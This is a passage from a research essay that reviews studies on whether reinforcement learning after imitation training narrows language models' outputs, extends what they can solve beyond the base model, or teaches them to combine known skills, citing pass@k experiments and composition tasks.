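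A small experiment suggests that the optimum can't be the whole explanation. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter language model equally for writing "1" or "2" in the right format. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers in all but one of the ordinary runs. Most ended on "1", which was the more likely answer from the start. The formula predicts that both answers survive in their original ratio, so it can't explain the runs that ended on "2", and it can explain a complete loss of "2" only if that answer was extremely rare at the start. Something else in the training process must contribute. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts, and proposes dividing each outcome's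 reward by its probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy changes the reward. Among the good outputs in a batch, they pick the one that the reference model finds most likely, call it $z$, and give every other good output $y$ the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\left(\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right).$$

The extra term exactly offsets the reference model's preference, so all good outputs are equally likely at the optimum. In the example with 9% and 0.6%, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.27 at $\beta=0.1$. With this method, called MARA, many runs on the number task ended with "1" and "2" about equally common. Reweighting can therefore broaden a model's outputs as well as narrow them. But MARA can give a bonus only to outputs that appear in the batch, so it protects rare good behaviors only if they still appear in the samples.

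### How much variety tuning removes in practice

By 2024, researchers widely associated RLHF with less varied outputs. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy among RLHF's known effects, along with probabilities that no longer match how often the model is right. GX-Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces diversity.

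In 2022, users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer to some open questions every time, and a widely read post blamed RLHF. OpenAI had instead tuned the model with supervised fine-tuning, partly on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, probably with very few from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. If some of them had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning could have copied their narrowness. But imitating only top-rated outputs also reweights a model toward whatever raters like, even without reinforcement learning.

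Later measurements suggest that SFT also reduces diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reported a 62% fall after fine-tuning for reasoning. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model, or chat models with one another as *NoveltyBench* does, therefore can't show how much of the loss comes from preference tuning.

GX-Chen and colleagues isolated the reinforcement learning stage by tuning Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations with a learned reward model. They tested the tuned model on creative questions and scored its answers with a second reward model they had not used in training. RLOO is a standard algorithm like GRPO, and the two versions of MARA use reverse and forward KL penalties. "Distinct kinds" is the average number of functionally different answers to a question.

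| Model | Reward on test | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

With the standard algorithms, variety of meaning fell by about 12%, while variety of wording rose by more than 20%. The number of distinct kinds of output hardly changed, with differences well within the standard error of about 0.25. This effect is much milder than the collapse in the number task. However, the starting model may already have been through chat tuning, and if so, the experiment would not measure any variety lost in those earlier stages.

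A model can lose variety overall without losing ways to succeed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, tuned two robot policies with reinforcement learning, raising their success rates from 41% to 75% and from 52% to 77%. During training, the robots' attempts became more alike overall, but the successful ones became more varied.

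## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) offers the most direct test of the premise that tuning mostly reweights what a model already produces, because an automatic check can score thousands of the model's attempts before and after tuning. On the strongest version of the premise, reinforcement learning only draws out behavior the base model already has. It makes correct answers more frequent on problems the base model could already solve, but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. If this is right, reinforcement learning can't restore whatever imitation training left out.

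### Where the base model catches up

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They took models that other groups had tuned with reinforcement learning and compared each with its starting model. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, all tuned directly from the base model with a reward only for correct final answers. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024, a 30-problem American competition. They drew 128 or 1,024 samples per problem, depending on the benchmark. They also tested coding and problems with pictures, where the starting models were already instruction-tuned.

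The tuned models did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its tuned version by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts.

Comparing individual problems shows the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the tuned model solved 19 of those and no others. In one block of coding problems, the starting model solved 23, and the tuned model solved 19 of those and one other.

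In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues themselves tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
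| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the decline in success over many attempts came after step 150. At that point, first-try success was still rising quickly on the training problems but had nearly stopped rising on new ones. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the training set, so some of the narrowing probably comes from repetition, as it did in supervised fine-tuning.

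The crossover in the headline result also did not appear in every comparison. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms in the same setup. On the new problems, pass@256 was between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six tuned models slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts.

Lower output entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a tuned model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its success over many attempts improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty left first-try success about the same and made pass@128 much worse, even though the penalty might be expected to preserve variety.

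### Whether the tuned model's reasoning was already there

A base model might solve the same problems as its tuned version by different reasoning. To test this, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, which is lower for text the model predicts better. They had the base and tuned models each write 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems. Under the base model, the tuned model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the lower-perplexity solutions among the base model's own. Yue and colleagues concluded that the tuned model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

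A sample of two problems is small, and an average over tokens can hide a single unlikely step on which the solution depends. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on an idea introduced by a single token, to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token adds 13.8 to the total loss but only 0.014 to the average, which raises the perplexity by 1.4%. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write it.

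Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model on worked solutions from its much stronger R1 model. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues attribute this to new reasoning patterns from the stronger model. This fits the earlier point that low coverage matters less when a developer has good demonstrations.

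### Problems gained and lost

The main early reply was ProRL (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on tasks that included logic puzzles. ProRL reported that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, including some tasks where the starting model had failed on every attempt. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model eventually outweighs the reward. ProRL avoids this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model in training.

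*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes several of ProRL's developers, then examined ProRL and other tuned models problem by problem. For most models, it drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 per problem in other subjects. It tested OLMo 2 only on mathematics, with 256 samples per problem. "Gained" problems are those that only the tuned model solved, and "lost" problems are those that only its starting model solved.

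| Tuned model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the starting models had solved many more problems than they had missed. ProRL lost 6.8% of the 2,563 problems its starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of the 841 it had not, although those 841 were presumably much harder. Some gains and losses are also due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average has only a 63% chance of solving it in any one set of 8,192. The consistent net loss across models is therefore better evidence than any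 single gain or loss.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues also retested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, focusing on tasks that ProRL's developers had called hard for the starting model. On a difficult graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles on the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including another version of graph coloring, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of the puzzles on the first attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

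The starting model appeared to fail some of these puzzles because of its formatting. The automatic check rejected answers such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters or a fraction in typesetting code. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and usually followed the expected format. Wu, Xuan and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the check more tolerant before they compared the models, so ProRL's three remaining advantages are harder to attribute to formatting.

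They also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model solved 40.8% of problems on the first attempt, and the fine-tuned model solved 36.0%. Within 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement learning model 55.2%. Across six benchmarks, fine-tuning never reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four and increased it on two.

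### Producing the gains without reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might produce the same gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with a procedure that favors whole answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, without any training or reward. On several benchmarks, the procedure's first answers were nearly as good as those of a model tuned with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better, while its repeated samples were more varied than the tuned model's. Reweighting the base model's answers can therefore account for much of the usual first-try gain. The result is weaker evidence about problems that the base model hardly ever solves.

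In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the models' internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all the reinforcement learning checkpoints together, so that each feature had the same meaning in every model.

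Du, Tang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter, already instruction-tuned model mainly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Artificially boosting the same features in the original model, without training the model itself, raised the share of correct answers in the required format to 19.2%.

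Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps in a separate run, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du, Tang and colleagues regard as a modest but real improvement in reasoning. An experiment with worked examples in the prompt also suggests that whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model depends on the task. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

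For the study's most quoted result, Du, Tang and colleagues tested a base model specialized in mathematics. They found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that its tuned version got right. They then drew 64 samples per problem from the base model.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

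The base model could solve all 29, so on these problems reinforcement learning only made success more frequent. But this is an easy test of the claim, because one wrong answer was enough to put a problem on the list, and the base model solved these problems almost one time in four on average. The test would not detect a gain on problems where the base model fails thousands of times in a row.

### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first

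Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the stage before reinforcement learning causes much of the sharpening. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran reinforcement learning directly, supervised fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning normally used one worked solution per question, while reinforcement learning used only the final answers.

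On GSM8K, direct reinforcement learning from a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 also rose substantially. From 10 billion tokens, it did about as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model had never trained on a worked solution to the questions. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning failed with some random seeds, and the reported figures exclude those runs.

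In the standard order, by contrast, fine-tuning raised both pass@1 and pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model has already been trained on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refines them, while a model without that training has to find its own.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening arises only when fine-tuning comes first. This conflicts with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still fell behind their base models over many attempts. The number of attempts may partly explain the conflict, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while the base models in the other study pulled ahead at tens or hundreds. The base models also differed greatly. A small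 model with little pretraining has many problems left to learn, while the Qwen2.5 models that Yue and colleagues used could already solve most of the benchmark problems if given enough attempts.

When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on all the available solutions, about 23 per question, fine-tuning beat direct reinforcement learning with 8 or 32 attempts per question. On MATH, a set of competition problems, fine-tuning was more effective than direct reinforcement learning even when it used only one solution per question.

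To address the weakness on MATH, they first tried a 4-billion-parameter model with the same pretraining data. It scored higher than the smaller model both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. They then kept the 1-billion-parameter model and added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and reasoning to its pretraining. This made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger and brought it level with fine-tuning. Checkpoints that could solve more problems within a given number of attempts generally solved more after reinforcement learning.

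This counts against the simple form of the narrowing argument. More imitation data made later tuning more effective when the data were relevant to the task, and larger models were no worse as starting points. It also supports the argument's concern about coverage, because reinforcement learning depended on how often the base model already succeeded.

Fine-tuning also lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried averaging an update from each method at every step. Among the methods that used one solution per question, this produced the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint. It also preserved abilities outside mathematics, but its pass@1 was lower.

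### When every attempt fails

Standard reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem on which all sampled attempts fail. In GRPO, the method behind most of these models, attempt $i$ at a problem influences training in proportion to

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a value of about 2.6 and each failure about -0.4, so training moves toward the success. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. At a success rate of one in 1,000, that happens in more than 99% of groups.

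Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a small number of solutions from a stronger model to help models start solving such problems. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to see how many attempts the model needed, then picked ten problems that took slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that lay just beyond the 256-attempt limit. The stronger model wrote solutions to these 20 problems. The researchers briefly trained the original model on the solutions, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle for a total of three rounds, so each model saw about 60 such solutions.

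Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved within 256 attempts. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but left 350 unsolved overall, including 38 that the starting models had solved. Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

The low starting scores are a reason for caution about the gain. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved only 17% of the AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that an older DeepSeek reasoning model, less than a fifth of the size, scored 83% on the same competition with the same number of attempts. Something in the setup, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered the starting scores. If so, some of the gain could come from adapting to the setup.

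Even if the result holds, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model on its own, because the solutions came from a stronger model. It does suggest that a few demonstrations may be enough for reinforcement learning to solve many problems it otherwise couldn't. People could write 60 examples of an aligned behavior, such as asking for clarification, in an afternoon.

### How far to trust pass@k

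The case for elicitation depends on pass@k at hundreds or thousands of attempts, where a single wrongly accepted answer can make a problem count as solved. Mathematics graders usually check only the final answer, so lucky guesses count too. This probably favors base models, because a model that spreads its attempts over many different answers has more chances to guess the right one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers were much more concentrated than its starting model's, with answer entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66, even though its token choices were slightly more varied. Some of the problems that tuned models "lost" may therefore be ones that their starting models never really solved.

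Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning to check whether correct answers were lucky guesses. Among GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had a sound solution for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the tuned model for four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's rare successes on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The coding results are more reliable, because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. Wu, Xuan and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who count an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Reinforcement learning looks better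 on that measure.

Contamination is harder to rule out. If benchmark problems and their solutions appeared in the pretraining data, a base model might occasionally recall an answer, and its pass@k would overstate how well it can reason. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list contamination among the main weaknesses of existing benchmarks. Newly generated puzzles reduce the problem, and ProRL kept its clearest advantages on such puzzles. Models also solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which they could not have done by recalling a published solution. But unless developers publish how they trained these models, outsiders can't tell how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from pretraining, demonstrations or search.

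### What "latent" could mean

Softmax gives every possible output a nonzero probability, so if "latent" meant only "possible", every behavior would be latent even in an untrained model. Yue and colleagues therefore rely on what a base model can do within a realistic number of attempts, and what counts as latent depends on that number. A base model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average has a 19% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts and an 81% chance within 8,192. If reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 90%, a test with 1,024 attempts would probably count this as expansion, and one with 8,192 as sharpening.

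For alignment, it matters more whether the behavior would occur during training. Yue and colleagues drew 8 attempts per problem at each training step, and 32 in one variant, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands they used for testing. If a behavior occurs once in 5,000 attempts, eight attempts at a single prompt will almost certainly all fail to produce it. But if developers want that behavior on 2,000 prompts and it is equally rare on each, one pass through them will produce about three successes in 16,000 attempts. Training can reinforce these, and the improvement may spread to the other prompts, as it did when tuning taught an image generator to follow position words. A behavior that occurs once in ten million attempts would still almost never appear.

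## Whether combining known skills counts as new behavior

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task about once in a million attempts ($0.5^{20}$). Someone who tested it 1,024 times would almost certainly see no successes and conclude that it can't do the task, although every step is familiar. Now suppose a developer trains the model on two-step versions. It solves a quarter of those, so a group of eight attempts has a 90% chance of including at least one success for reinforcement learning to reward. If this training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will complete the 20-step task 82% of the time, even though the developer never rewarded it for completing a 20-step task.

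The 20-step solution is new by the pass@k standard but was already latent if judged by its individual steps. For the narrowing argument, it is more useful to ask whether the model was missing an ingredient, meaning a step it couldn't perform at any useful rate, or a combination, meaning a series of steps it could perform separately but almost never put together.

The arithmetic assumes that a model that can do each step will also connect the steps correctly. Several groups have tested this with invented tasks, where they control which steps and combinations the model has seen. They can't do this with public mathematics benchmarks, because parts of the solutions may be in the pretraining data.

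### Learning to connect the steps

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct what each function does. In the second stage, the model saw only the names and had to predict the output of chains of functions, for instance one function applied to the result of another. They trained it on chains built from some of the functions and tested it on chains built from the others.

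| Second-stage training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct two-function solutions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function chains | 64% | 27% |

The model in the first row got about 90% of single functions right. If solving a chain required only the ability to compute each function, the model should have solved about 81% of two-function chains. It solved far fewer, so connecting the functions must be a separate skill. Reinforcement learning on pairs taught that skill, which carried over to functions and chain lengths absent from this stage of training. Accuracy on four-function chains rose from 1% to about 15%. The skill weakened as chains got longer, since accuracy on triples was below the roughly 51% that 64% on pairs would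 imply if every step were equally reliable.

The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills, but had practiced combining skills only on strings, solved 35% of the harder Countdown puzzles.

Yuan and colleagues call this a new skill, but their starting model already solved about 5% of three-function chains and had presumably seen a lot of nested code and mathematics in pretraining. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning greatly strengthened a weak ability to combine steps, not that it created the ability from nothing.

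A new combination can differ in structure as well as length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. They left out of training every puzzle whose solution has the form A/B + C, along with the four-number extensions of that form. After reinforcement learning, the model still used these forms correctly. The base model could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so the model learned when to use them.

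Some structures were much harder than others. The model's expressions were correct 88% of the time when a four-number solution divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three. Park and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of planning, because the model has to write the division sign before working out what to divide by.

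### When an ingredient is missing

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested whether a model needs separate skills before it can combine them. They invented biographies and asked questions that require both facts from the prompt and facts learned in training. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's chief editor, and the model would have to recall that person's business partner. One version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the two skills separately, by answering some questions from memory and others from the prompt. Another version trained directly on the mixed questions. The two versions' accuracy on mixed questions after supervised fine-tuning was as follows.

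| Fine-tuning data | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences | Sequences with an unpracticed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Mixed questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions then nearly doubled the scores in all three columns for the model that had learned the two skills separately. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalize well after the same training. Models that had instead been fine-tuned on a small share of the mixed questions also did not generalize well, even though they started from similar scores.

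The model with separate skills still trailed its tuned version after 512 attempts. But the model fine-tuned on all kinds of mixed questions caught up with its tuned version within about 32 attempts, much as base models did on mathematics benchmarks.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds new skills only when the model already has the basic ones. But the basic skills in their experiment were fairly advanced. The questions for each source, memory or the prompt, required chaining two to five facts, so the model had practiced chaining and lacked only practice switching between the two sources. It also answered at least 24% of the mixed questions correctly before reinforcement learning began, which left plenty of correct answers to reward.

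Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the pretraining too. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. In one experiment, the pretraining data used an unusual setting (a school rather than a zoo, say) only in problems with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used the common and the unusual setting equally often, with problems of up to 20 operations.

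When the unusual setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve problems in it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even the longest problems. A small number of very simple examples was enough, and the model could carry over the more complex reasoning from the common setting.

The effect of scale depends on whether the requirement is a share of the corpus or an absolute amount. Adding unrelated text lowers an ingredient's share but not its amount, so it could do harm only if the share matters. The experiment can't separate the two because it kept the corpus size fixed, so one percent was always about 100 million tokens.

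Reinforcement learning on tasks that require a skill missing from fine-tuning only partly makes up for the omission. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues and left four of them out of supervised fine-tuning, then included all the functions in reinforcement learning. Accuracy on new three-step chains reached 36%, compared with 55% when fine-tuning had covered every function.

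A known skill can also be a way of approaching a problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems in which unfamiliar symbols replaced the numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model trained only on solutions that work forward from the start scored 10.7% on the second kind before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after, and it never produced the backward method. A model also trained on solutions that work backward from the result improved from 27.1% to 94.1%. It had been choosing between the two methods at random, and during reinforcement learning it learned which one suits each kind of problem.

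Pretraining on the individual steps may not be enough either. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports an experiment with invented rules for rewriting symbols, in which reinforcement learning produced multistep procedures that the pretrained model rarely sampled. The procedures emerged only if pretraining had organized the individual rules into working sequences.

### Why the experiments disagree

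Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran a test that seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. They linked several of their arithmetic problems, so that the answer to one became part of the next. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one model on data that included two linked problems and another on single problems only, then trained both with reinforcement learning on three to five linked problems. The first model improved substantially, but the second didn't improve at all, although it had the skills for each part. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills but doesn't teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge the tension with the earlier result.

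Other groups found that training models on skills separately does little to help them with tasks that combine those skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on individual mathematical skills with reinforcement learning. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on those skills but mostly failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to update data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single insertions and deletions gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences of them, while training on the sequences improved performance on both the sequences and the single operations. A small trial in which models had to call software tools showed the same asymmetry.

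He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the chance of failing a task of $T$ steps:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single steps in training, and $C_T$ measures how much more often a situation occurs in a whole task than in single-step training. $C_T$ is at least $T$, provided the model can get through every step without a mistake. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is at least 20%. If one situation is ten times rarer in single-step training than in full tasks, the bound rises to 200% and guarantees nothing. A list that has already gone through several insertions and deletions could be such a situation.

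Yuan and colleagues' model also failed to chain functions when reinforcement learning rewarded only single ones. Kong and colleagues compared rewarding single functions with rewarding chains, starting from the same fine-tuned model, which solved 4.8% of new four-step chains. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on three-step chains raised it to 42.6%.

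The remaining model gained nothing from linked problems, even though it was rewarded for linking them. It trained only on groups of three to five problems, never on pairs. It had eight attempts per problem and was rewarded only for the final answer, so it would have learned nothing if it almost never solved a group of three. Rewarding the same model for solving pairs would show whether it needed examples or just easier problems, but the experiment didn't include this.

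In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that difficulty can be the obstacle even for a model that has seen examples. They trained a small model on chains of one and two string operations, then rewarded it only for chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer, so it never received a reward, even with twice the sampling budget.

They then had the model solve such chains one operation at a time, while a program passed each answer on to the next step. Only 77% of the resulting solutions were correct, but after a short round of fine-tuning on them, reinforcement learning improved the model steadily. The model had solved each step itself, so it had lacked only the ability to combine the steps, though the researchers had to tell it how to divide the task.

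| Experiment | Chains seen in earlier training | Chains rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| String functions, 8-billion-parameter model | None with these functions | Two functions | Improved, including on longer chains |
| Symbol arithmetic, single problems only | No linked problems | Three to five problems | No improvement |
| Symbol arithmetic, with linked examples | Two problems | Three to five problems | Large improvement |
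| String functions, small model | Two operations | Five operations | No success to reward |
| The same small model after extra fine-tuning | Solutions assembled from its own steps | Five operations | Steady improvement |

The rows also differ in model and task, so the table alone can't establish what caused the different results. Zhang and colleagues come closest to isolating difficulty, because they varied it while keeping the base model the same. Their base model had trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations brought no comparable gain. On problems within the pretraining range, every version of reinforcement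 learning raised first-try success but not pass@128. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why studies on mathematics benchmarks, which pretraining covers well, find only sharpening.

Together, the results point to one condition. Tuning can build a new combination if the model can already perform the steps and the reward covers tasks that need them together, as long as some of those tasks are easy enough for the model to succeed occasionally. Kong and colleagues derive a similar requirement. In their analysis, the training signal for a particular step in a particular context is proportional to

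$$p(1-p)\Delta,$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that contain it and $\Delta$ is how much more often those attempts succeed than the others. If $p$ is 0.1, the signal is about 90,000 times stronger than if $p$ is one in a million.

### What imitation has to supply

The second premise of the narrowing argument is that tuning mostly reweights what a model already produces. This is therefore wrong for whole outputs, since tuning can make a model reliably produce a long solution that the base model would almost never have produced. The premise is more accurate for single steps and methods. In these experiments, reinforcement learning seldom taught the model steps or methods that earlier training had left out.

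This makes the rest of the argument harder to establish. To make a behavior unavailable, more imitation data would have to make its component skills rare, and those skills usually occur in many more contexts than the complete behavior does. For example, asking for clarification during a long task requires a model to notice that two instructions conflict, ask about the conflict, and wait for the answer before continuing. Editors' notes and customer emails contain many examples of the first two skills. Waiting may be harder to learn from text because text seldom shows anyone doing it.

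If the model has all three skills, a developer could start with short tasks in which it sometimes stops to ask, reward it for doing so, and then lengthen the tasks. If the model never waits, the developer could first train it on a modest number of simple demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues found that training on demonstrations first helps even when reinforcement learning alone makes progress. With the same total computation, imitation on problems of intermediate difficulty followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

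The experiments all used tasks whose answers a program can check, and most of the models were small. A program can't easily check whether a question was worth asking, and an inaccurate reward could train the model to combine the same skills into a habit of asking about everything.

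## What imitation leaves out in robot policies

If a robot arm needs a minute per attempt, 1,024 attempts take 17 hours, and someone has to put the objects back after each one. Developers of language models routinely draw that many samples, but a robot has far fewer chances to produce a wanted behavior by chance.

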